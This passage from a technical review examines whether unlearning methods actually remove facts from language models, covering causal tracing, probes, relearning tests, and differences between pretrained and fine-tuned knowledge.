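The earlier work on middle MLPs relied on causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. A researcher corrupts the subject of a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores one hidden state at a time from a run on the clean prompt. If restoring a hidden state brings back the correct answer, information about the answer passes through that state. Researchers often check such a location by editing the weights there and seeing whether the answer changes.

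*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the location identified by causal tracing does not predict the best place to edit. A successful edit at that location is therefore a weak check on the tracing result. It doesn't show that stronger tracing results lead to better edits, that the edit had to be made there, or that another layer wouldn't have worked better.

The ability to change an answer by updating different layers shows that many layers can influence the output, not that each one contains the fact. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a late layer can add a strong signal for "1949" that overrides an earlier one for "1948" without changing the weights that produced the earlier signal.

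Switching off parts of a network gives better evidence for redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so encourages backups to develop. They also found that late MLPs normally reduce the score of the model's most likely token.

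This second effect could produce some compensation without any spare copy. Suppose that two attention layers add 4 and 2 to the score of the right answer, and a late MLP subtracts half of the total, so the final score is 3. With the first layer disabled, the MLP receives a total of 2 and subtracts 1, so the final score is 1. The score falls by 2 rather than 4 because the MLP subtracts less, even though nothing replaces the missing contribution.

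If a second attention layer does contribute more, the model has a spare way of extracting the answer. Both layers might still extract it from the same subject representation, which the early MLPs produced once. Showing that the fact is stored redundantly would require finding two sets of weights such that disabling either one leaves the fact available but disabling both removes it. The Hydra effect makes such pairs more plausible but doesn't show how many copies of any fact the model has.

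Facts can also be redundant because they follow from one another. In one example from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), the fact to be unlearned is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. But the model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and the study's family rules imply the first fact from those two. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 400 invented family relationships and 300 biographical facts, then tried to unlearn one relationship at a time, along with enough others that it could no longer be deduced.

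For some relationships, this meant forgetting more than ten facts. No method removed 80% of the necessary facts on average while keeping 80% of the rest. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the rest at the required level of forgetting. This redundancy doesn't depend on how the network stores facts. A larger update wouldn't solve the problem, because even a model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child would still contain the answer if it had learned the other two facts. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal doesn't cover this case because it includes only unguessable facts.

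### Restoring an unlearned model piece by piece

Hong and colleagues tested which changes inside a model produce the effect of unlearning. They treated each MLP as a memory that stores value vectors and combines them according to a set of coefficients:

$$m^{\ell} = \sum_i c_i^{\ell}\, v_i^{\ell}$$

The value vectors v are weights that stay the same for every input, and many researchers believe they hold factual content. The coefficients c depend on the input and determine how much each vector contributes. If unlearning erased a fact from the MLPs, the value vectors should have changed. If it only blocked access to the fact, the change should be in the coefficients or in attention.

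The experiments used Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, a model with public pretraining data. For each model, Hong and colleagues chose ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars, and collected 6,000 passages on each from the pretraining data or, for Llama, a public replica. They unlearned the concepts with gradient difference or DPO. Then they put back one kind of component from the original model, in five consecutive layers at a time, and measured how far the output returned to normal:

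$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring}}{\text{error before restoring}}$$

The error is the mean squared difference between the model's token scores and the original model's, averaged over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions. If restoring a component reduces the error from 4 to 0.8, an 80% reduction, the knowledge recovery score (KRS) is 0.8. A score of 1 means the output matches the original model's.

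In the first set of experiments, restoring one component could affect the components after it. Hong and colleagues then repeated the experiments with the other components held in their unlearned state.

| Restored component | KRS, other components free to respond | KRS, other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 | about 0.08 in Llama, 0.2 in OLMo |
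| MLP coefficients in the last layers | 0.8 or above | 0.8 or above |

Restoring the coefficients and attention together raised the score above 0.9. Hong and colleagues therefore conclude that the change in retrieval is mostly in the coefficients of the last few layers.

The low score for value vectors does not by itself show that unlearning left them intact. If unlearning had damaged a vector and also pushed its coefficient close to zero, restoring the vector alone would have no effect. The high score for coefficients is better evidence, because it shows that the unlearned value vectors in the last layers still work when they receive the original coefficients.

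But the original model computed those coefficients using its own intact early layers, so they may already encode the answer. A high score therefore doesn't prove that someone could recover the fact from the unlearned weights alone. It does show that most of the change in output passed through the late coefficients, where one would expect a suppression mechanism to act.

Changing the last layers may also explain some of the side effects. In a separate test of four unlearning methods, Hong and colleagues found that as answers about the target drifted away from the original model's, so did answers to unrelated questions, which a selective deletion should have left unchanged.

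### What a probe reads

Researchers can also examine the unlearned model without restoring anything from the original. They train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's hidden states to find out what information those states reveal. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) used a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to look for traces of memorised text.

A four-layer transformer with about 810,000 weights was first trained until it completed a secret sentence with probability 1.000. Causal tracing pointed to one of the network's 32 attention heads. Training only that head to stop recalling the secret reduced the probability to 0.0000035 without harming predictions on other text, but the probe still scored 1.000.

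This probe, however, only distinguished memorised text from similar text the network had not memorised, and did not read out the secret itself. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the probe is saturated by construction in a network with only one secret, because the memorised class contains a single example.

A second network with nine secrets gave a better test. Rupa and Andy trained the probe on some of the memorised prompts and tested whether it could classify another that wasn't in its training set. It scored 1.000 on the original network and on one whose stored associations they had edited directly. They then trained a copy of the original to imitate a clean network, which had been trained on the same prompts with random endings and so had never memorised any secret. The copy's probability of completing a secret fell to about 0.00003, yet the probe's best score on it was 0.922, compared with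 0.661 on the clean network. This is good evidence that the copy retained a trace that a network without the secrets lacks. The trace may show only that the network once memorised an ending for the prompt, not what that ending was.

The results for a pretrained model are harder to interpret. Rupa and Andy used four methods to try to make Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, unlearn passages such as software licences. At the last layer, the probe scored 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 afterwards. But the test used so few passages that chance could also produce high scores. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the best score across five layers was also 0.929.

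Part of what the probe detects in Pythia doesn't come from training. Rupa and Andy took the probe's accuracy on memorised text and subtracted its accuracy at distinguishing two kinds of unmemorised text. The difference averaged 0.323 across the layers of the trained model and 0.188 in a network with random weights. But in the last layer, it was 0.241 in the trained model and slightly negative in the random one, so the signal there seems to come from pretraining.

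A model may make little use of what a probe finds. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction w, a vector of length 1, from Pythia's hidden states at the fourth layer:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

This reduced the memorisation signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised passages, and the probability of each token fell by at most about 11% on average. The direction that revealed memorisation was mostly separate from whatever produced the text. A successful probe after unlearning could therefore be detecting a by-product of memorisation that wouldn't help anyone recover the passage.

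A low probe score can also be misleading. Rupa and Andy developed a training method that makes memorised and control text look alike along the probe's direction. At the last layer of the resulting model, a new probe misclassified every held-out sequence, for an accuracy of zero. Swapping its two labels would have given a perfect score, so the information was still there. Accuracy near 0.5 would have suggested that this kind of probe couldn't find it.

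Relearning tests on the small transformer gave mixed results. After the edit to the single head, one step of training on the secret brought its probability back above 0.90. But the unedited network took two steps on the same test, and the test did not include a control network that had never learned the secret, so the quick return could be ordinary learning of one short sentence. When Rupa and Andy trained the edited network on other text for 50 steps, the probability stayed below 0.0026, and in a network that started from random weights it stayed below 0.016. Unlike in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, training on other material did not revive what the network had forgotten.

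### Information in hidden states and outputs

A model's hidden states can contain information that its output does not reveal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) derives separate bounds for hidden states and outputs. In the final step of a language model, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so moving the hidden state in a direction that raises all scores equally doesn't change the output.

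Reisizadeh and colleagues call v ε-insensitive if its effects on the scores are within ε of being equal. Let S be the sensitive answer, and suppose the hidden state's position along v is a value μ_S that depends on the answer, plus independent bell-shaped noise with variance τ². Then

$$I(S;R) \geq \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

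where Z is the next token, C is the text so far, and N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. The first bound says how much the hidden state must reveal about the answer, and the second how much the output can reveal.

Suppose that μ_S is normally distributed with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.01, and ε is 0.01. The hidden state then carries at least 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) of information about the answer, while the output carries at most 0.0001 nats. A developer could therefore make the output almost uninformative by changing only W, which leaves the hidden state unchanged.

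The first bound is uninformative when the answer is one of a limited number of options, such as a year or a name. The entropy power of such a variable is zero, so the bound guarantees only that the information is at least zero. The separation can still occur in these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the hidden state is +1 for 1948 and −1 for 1949 with little noise, the year can be recovered from it almost perfectly, and an insensitive W would hide the year.

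The mutual information here also differs from the one in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. Deeb and Roger vary the answer to a single question, while Reisizadeh and colleagues keep the answers fixed and vary the question. Under the second approach, a hidden state that only identifies the question has high mutual information with the answer, even if the model never learned it, because anyone with an answer key could look it up. The theorem also shows only that outputs and hidden states can differ in how much information they carry about the answer. Experiments are needed to establish whether they do after unlearning.

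Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned models with generative probes. At each layer, they trained a new output matrix to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states, using 80% of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP's biology questions, the probes generally recovered more of the forgotten information than appeared in the model's own answers. For example, when asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

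Some of this knowledge may have come from training the probe. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe keeping questions about the same author together when separating training and test questions. A probe could learn about an author from a training question and use it to answer a test question. They also don't describe testing a probe on a model that had never seen the forget set, which would show how well a probe can score without any surviving knowledge.

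Their results for RMU show that the choice of probe matters. On WMDP, RMU had held up well against linear probes in earlier tests, but the generative probes recovered more knowledge from it than from NPO. Deeb and Roger report that linear probes don't reach high accuracy on RMU models, yet jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, can still extract the knowledge. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present, either because the information is in a form the probe can't detect or because it is in weights that the researcher's prompts don't activate.

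A probe might detect a fact at 20 successive layers even though only one of them stores it. Once an early layer has written the fact into the residual stream, it stays there through later layers unless something cancels it. Detecting a fact at many layers therefore doesn't show that the model stores many copies of it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested whether hiding information from probes makes it harder to relearn. Their method, PARS, adds a penalty to NPO for information that a set of probes can recover. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the MUSE-News forget set, the score for word-for-word recall was 26.8 with PARS and 41.5 with NPO alone. The score for questions about the same articles was 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with NPO, compared with 63.7 before any unlearning. On TOFU, both methods ended at 20.4, although PARS had started lower. Hiding information from the probes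 slowed relearning on one benchmark, but much of the knowledge still came back.

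## Facts learned in pretraining compared with facts learned in fine-tuning

If pretraining makes facts hard to erase by spreading them through the network, facts added later in a short round of fine-tuning should be easier to erase. Deeb and Roger applied the same three unlearning methods and the same relearning test to both kinds of fact. With two of the methods, the results for the two kinds were very different.

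### Retraining on some facts and testing the rest

The test is to retrain the unlearned model on a random part of the forgotten facts, called T, and measure its accuracy on the rest, V. Knowing the facts in T does not help the model guess those in V. If unlearning only discouraged the model from giving answers of this kind, training on T should also restore its accuracy on V.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets for this test. Three cover knowledge from pretraining: Years (dated events of the twentieth century), MMLU questions sorted into subject categories with little in common, and a filtered version of WMDP. WMDP contains near-duplicates, so they cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs random names with random birth years. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on these pairs before unlearning them.

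Each test used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The unlearning text consisted of plain sentences, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by spoiling one format. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. The main measure was

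$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 53%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has only 28 of the original's 35 points above chance, or 80%.

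For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, training on T restored most of the dates in Years. Facts often returned even when the unlearning objective had no retain term. This counts somewhat against the idea that superposition protects them, since that objective did not penalise damage to other knowledge.

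For the birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. After RMU it was still high.

An error in the data hid this contrast in an earlier version of the paper, where the birthdays also came back after unlearning. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the information no longer came back after the two methods. They do not explain why a few duplicates mattered so much, and they note that the contrast depends on a single fine-tuned dataset.

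### Facts confined to half the layers

A low recovery rate could also mean that the test failed to find birthdays that were still in the weights. To check whether the test could find hidden birthdays, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained them. They froze the second half of the layers and fine-tuned the first half on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second half only. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to stop outputting some people's birth years while still outputting others'.

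The best of many attempts lowered accuracy to 35% on the forget set and kept it at 82% on the retain set. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, which makes removal a more likely explanation for the low recovery in the main experiment. The result also shows that the same method suppresses facts when it cannot change the weights that store them. But accuracy reached only 83%, rather than 98%, even though unlearning had not changed the first half of the network, so the test can miss some of the information a model still holds. Deeb and Roger also caution that facts hidden in this artificial way may be easier or harder to recover than facts hidden by ordinary unlearning.

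### Does retraining teach the facts again?

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that further training effectively produces a new model instead of probing the unlearned one, because it changes the weights. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) give evidence that the new model may have learned the answers during the test. They trained Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers to them. A researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for surviving knowledge.

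Separating T from V is meant to rule this out. Let Y be the answers in V, θᵤ the unlearned weights and A the retrained model. Retraining computes A from θᵤ and T, along with random choices that have nothing to do with Y, so

$$I(A;\,Y) \leq I(\theta_u, T;\,Y)$$

The retrained model cannot contain more information about the answers than the unlearned weights and T combined. If T reveals nothing about the answers, the information must have come from the unlearned weights, even though A is a new model.

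The argument depends on T and V being independent. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger checked this by taking a model that had never seen any of the pairs and training it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the best result from several learning rates and stages of training raises the figure. The control also helps interpret the recovery rates. If the model that had learned the birthdays scored about 98%, as in the layer test, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of 34%, close to that of a model that never knew them.

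No such control exists for the pretrained facts, because the model already knew them. Dividing by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining accounts for practice with the question format, but it would not show whether the model learned some of the answers in V from T.

Other experiments make reteaching an unlikely explanation for most of the recovery. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a test by Jakub Łucki and others in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, though so few examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

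Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained unlearned models on general web text. The unlearning method RMU lowered an eight-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on biology questions from 69.6% to 13.6%, and this training returned it to 69.5%. In most tests, 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery. Guessing would score about 25%, so an accuracy of 13.6% suggests that the unlearned model often failed to answer at all and that some of the gain came from answering again. But answering again with guesses would have raised accuracy only to that level.

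The format of the questions also affects the result. Feng and colleagues found that relearning needed fewer examples when the relearning and unlearning data had the same format. Retrained models recovered their original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when the score depended on which letter (A to D) they rated most probable, but not when it depended on the probability of each answer's text, especially after NPO. A low score in one format may mean only that the information is hard to reach that way, but if a model does much better than a suitable control in any format, its weights must contain the information.

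As with any relearning test, a low score on V doesn't prove that the information was removed, because the tester may have used the wrong settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they used elsewhere, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, because their parts are seldom independent.

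*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) handles dependent facts differently, by giving a retrained model and the unlearned model the same further training and comparing their scores. Anything the models learn from this training should affect both scores. The experiments use knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between vectors. The same comparison for facts a language model learned in pretraining would require another pretraining run.

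### Fine-tuned facts that came back

Fine-tuned facts do not always disappear so easily. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then trained the model either on questions about other authors' full names, in the same form as the forgotten questions, or on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces, occupations and other details.

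With all three unlearning methods, training on questions about other authors' names restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors' names restored some forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though they could contain the missing name. After SCRUB, the questions about other authors' names restored all the forgotten names. An answer counted only if it gave the exact full name. A model could hardly have guessed that from other people's names, so the information must have survived unlearning.

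Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that training on questions of the same form moved the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten names. They also found that paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning made the names much harder to recover. Paraphrasing might explain some of the difference from the birthday experiment, where Deeb and Roger's unlearning text gave each birth year in several phrasings. It can't explain the contrast with pretrained facts, which came back even though Deeb and Roger paraphrased them too.

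Evidence from hidden states is less direct. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning fine-tuned knowledge and found almost no change in the first two thirds of the layers. The paper takes this as a sign that those layers still encode the knowledge. But fine-tuning may have changed them only slightly, in which case undoing its effect there would also leave the hidden states nearly the same.

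### Real and invented faces and landmarks

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compares what models that handle images and text know about real people and landmarks with what they learned about invented ones in fine-tuning. When the unlearning method NPO was applied with identical settings, both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B lost most of their performance on the invented subjects within the first pass through the data, while their knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some barely worked and others ruined the model.

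These results show how quickly the models stopped giving correct answers, but without a relearning test they don't show whether the knowledge was erased from the weights. Both the fine-tuning and the unlearning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The paper notes that training all the weights might give different results.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) compared the side effects of making LLaVA-1.5-13B forget 50 fictional people it had learned by fine-tuning and 20 celebrities it already knew. Forgetting the fictional people lowered its score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while forgetting the celebrities lowered it by over 90%. However, *PULSE* reports using LoRA for the fictional people and does not mention it for the celebrities. If the celebrity experiment trained all the weights, that could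 account for some of the damage.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* also offers a theoretical reason for the difference, in the proof mentioned earlier. For fine-tuned knowledge, a developer can return to the weights θ₀ from before fine-tuning, which never contained the target and have lost nothing else. For pretrained knowledge, θ₀ already contains it. Suppose that the score on the target must fall by γ, and that moving the weights by a distance d can lower it by at most Kd. The update must then have a length of at least γ/K. The proof also assumes that any update of length d reduces the score on other knowledge by at least μd²/2, apart from a possible gain of at most ε₀d. If ε₀ is small enough, the loss is at least

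$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

For example, if γ = 1, K = 10, μ = 4 and ε₀ = 0.1, the update must be at least 0.1 long, and the score on other knowledge must fall by at least 0.01.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that moving in any direction in weight space damages other knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* acknowledges that this assumption is strong. The toy memory with orthogonal keys violates it, because erasing one fact there left every other answer unchanged. Returning to θ₀ is also not a real solution for a benchmark such as TOFU, because the model learned the authors it should keep in the same round of fine-tuning as the ones it should forget, so going back would erase them all.

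The same paper shows that pretrained knowledge can survive because a model can reach it from more than one kind of input. RMU lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the target subjects from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the questions gave the subject's name instead of a picture, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model had lost the link between the pictures and what it knew about the subjects, but most of that knowledge remained.

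### How often the model saw the fact

A model learns about real celebrities in pretraining and invented ones in fine-tuning, but it has also seen the real ones far more often. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, isolated the effect of repetition by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. They included one group of biographies ten times as often as the rest, with varied wording. Each model learned all the groups in the same training run, so the stage of training could not explain any difference between them.

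The researchers then used questions and answers to make the models unlearn people's employers. In the smallest model, with 20 million weights, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on those questions below 20% for both frequent and infrequent biographies. But when they gave the model the start of a biography and let it continue, it was about 20 percentage points more accurate for the frequent group. The details were random, so the frequent biographies were not more closely connected to other knowledge. The difference must have come from the extra exposures or their more varied wording.

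The same pattern appeared in models of up to 210 million weights and with SimNPO. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models, where unlearning suppressed the answers but left more of the biographies intact. Training the models to reply "I don't know" left biography completion at 98% or higher for both groups.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared near each other in that data, then made the model unlearn either frequent or rare pairs. The typical frequent pair appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. Frequent facts were harder to suppress in paraphrased questions. Where unlearning did suppress them, the model still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false version of the test. Repetition is harder to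 separate from other causes here, because a famous capital is also connected to more of what the model knows. Neither experiment included a relearning test, so a rare fact that disappeared from every output could still have been in the weights.

Frequency may matter less in ordinary fine-tuning, where forgetting is not the goal. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 biological terms whose catalogue numbers a model already knew. Fine-tuning damaged the model's knowledge of 24, and a term's popularity in the corpus did not significantly predict which. With only 43 terms, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

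### Why fine-tuned facts might be easier to erase

Distributed storage would explain the contrast between pretrained and fine-tuned facts, but none of these experiments measured how many copies of a fact the models held. Repetition explains some of the contrast, since it matters even when the model learns all the facts in one training run. Repetition could create more copies of a fact or strengthen the existing ones.

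Entanglement with other knowledge explains the side effects of erasing facts better than it explains why facts survive. It could be why making LLaVA forget celebrities damaged the model so badly. But in Deeb and Roger's models, dropping the retain term, which protects other knowledge, often did not make the facts much easier to erase. It should have if the need to protect other knowledge were what kept those facts in the models.

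The birthday results fit best with a simpler explanation, that gradient difference can reverse a recent update. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the birthdays, and gradient difference then raises it, starting from the fine-tuned weights. Deeb and Roger suspect that the changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easy to undo. This would also explain two of the exceptions. RMU does not directly raise the loss on the facts, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reverse the update, and the birthdays came back. In the layer test, gradient difference could not alter the weights that fine-tuning had changed, and the birthdays came back there too. The TOFU names that returned after gradient ascent fit less well, unless 50 steps only partly reversed the update.

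Unlearning is also a recent update, so further training might reverse it just as easily. Kodama and colleagues saw this in their small logical networks. When training on unrelated clauses restored a forgotten one, they measured what fraction of the change in the weights directly reversed the change made by unlearning. It was close to 1 in every case they tried.

To test whether facts learned later are easier to erase because of when they were learned or because they were repeated less often, researchers would need to teach a model the same kind of invented facts at different stages of training, with the same number of exposures, and then remove them with the same unlearning method. If the later facts were still easier to erase, repetition could not be the reason. If the difference disappeared, the stage of training would matter less than it now appears to.

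### Results on TOFU

Six of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks reviewed in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* rely on knowledge taught by fine-tuning, as TOFU and MUSE do. A method that only reverses recent training could do well on all of these and still fail on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts as well. The rankings of methods by weight distance and FRAG came mostly from TOFU, so they also need to be checked on pretrained facts.

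An unlearning method's failure on TOFU is more informative than its success. If a method leaves recently learned names in the weights, there is little reason to expect it to remove facts the model has seen thousands of times. But an apparent failure still needs a control, because training on some TOFU questions can improve a model's answers to others it never learned, as Feng and colleagues found with Phi-1.5.

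A suitable control would be a counterfactual model, one trained without the facts to be forgotten. Making one takes little compute for TOFU but much more for real pretrained facts. Researchers could study facts learned in pretraining and still have a counterfactual model by training small models from scratch on invented biographies, as Krishnan and colleagues did, but these models would be much smaller than the ones from which developers want to remove facts.

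## What happens when fine-tuning continues for much longer

Unlearning runs are usually short, which may be one reason knowledge survives them. To test longer training, Luo and colleagues taught small transformers an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them for up to ten million steps on data that left out half of the grammar's rules. In their main experiment, that was ten times the length of pretraining.

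### Deleting rules from a grammar

The grammar builds a sequence of 16 tokens in four levels. It starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and so on. Each symbol has six possible pairs, called synonyms. If A can become either BC or DE, a network that has learned the grammar treats BC and DE as equivalent forms of A and predicts the same continuation after either. No pair belongs to two symbols, so the researchers could always work out which rules had produced a sequence.

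A network with 12.6 million weights was pretrained on the full grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The loss contained no special penalty for the other three. If DE is one of the omitted pairs, the network should stop writing it but might still recognise it as a spelling of A.

Luo and colleagues measured writing and recognition separately. For writing, they had the network generate sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. At first, it did so half the time. For recognition, they took a sequence that followed the kept rules, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, and scored how similar the network's hidden states were for the two versions. A score near 1 meant the network still represented the synonyms alike. For reference, they measured the same score after swapping in a different symbol altogether.

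The network soon almost stopped using the deleted rules in its output, but the recognition score stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the network still predicted the next token almost as well as possible from contexts written mostly in deleted rules. Given the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, it usually completed the sequence correctly using kept ones. The recognition score fell towards the reference value only much later, and predictions from contexts written mostly in deleted rules got worse at the same time.

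### Steady pushes and random ones

The explanation that Luo and colleagues propose depends on how far repeated updates move a weight. They used Adam, a common optimiser that makes each update to a weight about as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If t updates all push the weight in the same direction, it moves by about ηt. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels out and the weight typically moves by about η√t. Moving it by a distance d therefore takes

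$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

With a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steps if the updates all go in the same direction and 10,000 if their directions are random. Cutting the learning rate to 0.00003 raises these to about 333 steps (3.3 times as many) and 111,000 steps (11 times as many).

Luo and colleagues hypothesised that a steady gradient stops the network from writing the deleted rules, while random differences between batches gradually reduce its ability to recognise them. They tested this with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. As predicted, the time to suppress the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose the representations was inversely proportional to its square. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights also grew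 roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) had already found that random sampling of the training data can make representations drift after training is complete, without measurably changing performance. In the grammar experiment, nothing in the fine-tuning data corrected the drift for deleted rules.

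The order of events also fits this account. Suppression began at the bottom level of the grammar and reached the top last. Luo and colleagues' formula predicts that, with three rules kept per symbol, the top level will take about five times as long as the bottom because its training signal is weaker. They derived the formula from the first step of a simplified model and acknowledge that its assumptions hold only for the bottom level, though the measured times fit it at all four levels. The representations, by contrast, began to decay at about the same time at the three levels they measured.

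The continuing pressure against the deleted rules might still have been damaging the representations. To check, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token to which the network already assigned a very low probability. The network's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed as quickly as before.

They also tried pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values θ₀ at every step:

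$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

Pulling the weights toward θ₀ did not slow suppression, but a strong enough pull stopped the weights from drifting further and preserved the representations for the whole run. Weight decay, which uses the same formula with zero in place of θ₀, made the representations disappear sooner. It takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to act, or 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. Weight decay may also have helped Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers resist relearning after fine-tuning on retained images.

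Luo and colleagues used a pull toward the pretrained weights to change how far the weights could move while keeping the data the same, so their experiment provides better evidence about weight distance than a correlation does. Staying close to the pretrained weights protected the representations from random drift, but it might not protect them from a short update aimed directly at them, which the experiment did not test.

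### Relearning before and after the drift

To test whether the rules were gone, Luo and colleagues took networks from different points in fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. Networks taken after suppression but before the representations decayed relearned deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Networks taken at the end of fine-tuning kept this advantage only at the top level and took longer than a new network at the other levels. These results come from a single run.

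Relearning speed alone can be a misleading measure of what a network has lost. Rules at the bottom level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch even when their representations were intact, because a new network learns them in very few steps, while a fine-tuned network must first undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed at every level before the representations started to decay, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely.

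A new network is also an imperfect control because it has to learn the rules that were kept during fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues used a better control when they repeated the experiment with natural language. They pretrained a transformer with 34 million weights on passages whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Their control was another model pretrained only on English.

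The bilingual model stopped producing much French well before step 100, but at step 100 it could still relearn French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning took nearly as long as learning French did for the model never trained on it. Over the same period, the hidden states for normal French sentences and for ones with shuffled tokens became more alike, which suggests that the model was representing less of the sentences' meaning. The pattern was similar with English and Turkish, which have less structure in common.

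This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can erase most of what a model learned in pretraining, rather than only suppress it. It took only 1,000 steps, 1% of the length of pretraining. But the learning-rate test covered only the grammar, so it isn't clear whether random drift erased the French or training on English overwrote it more directly.

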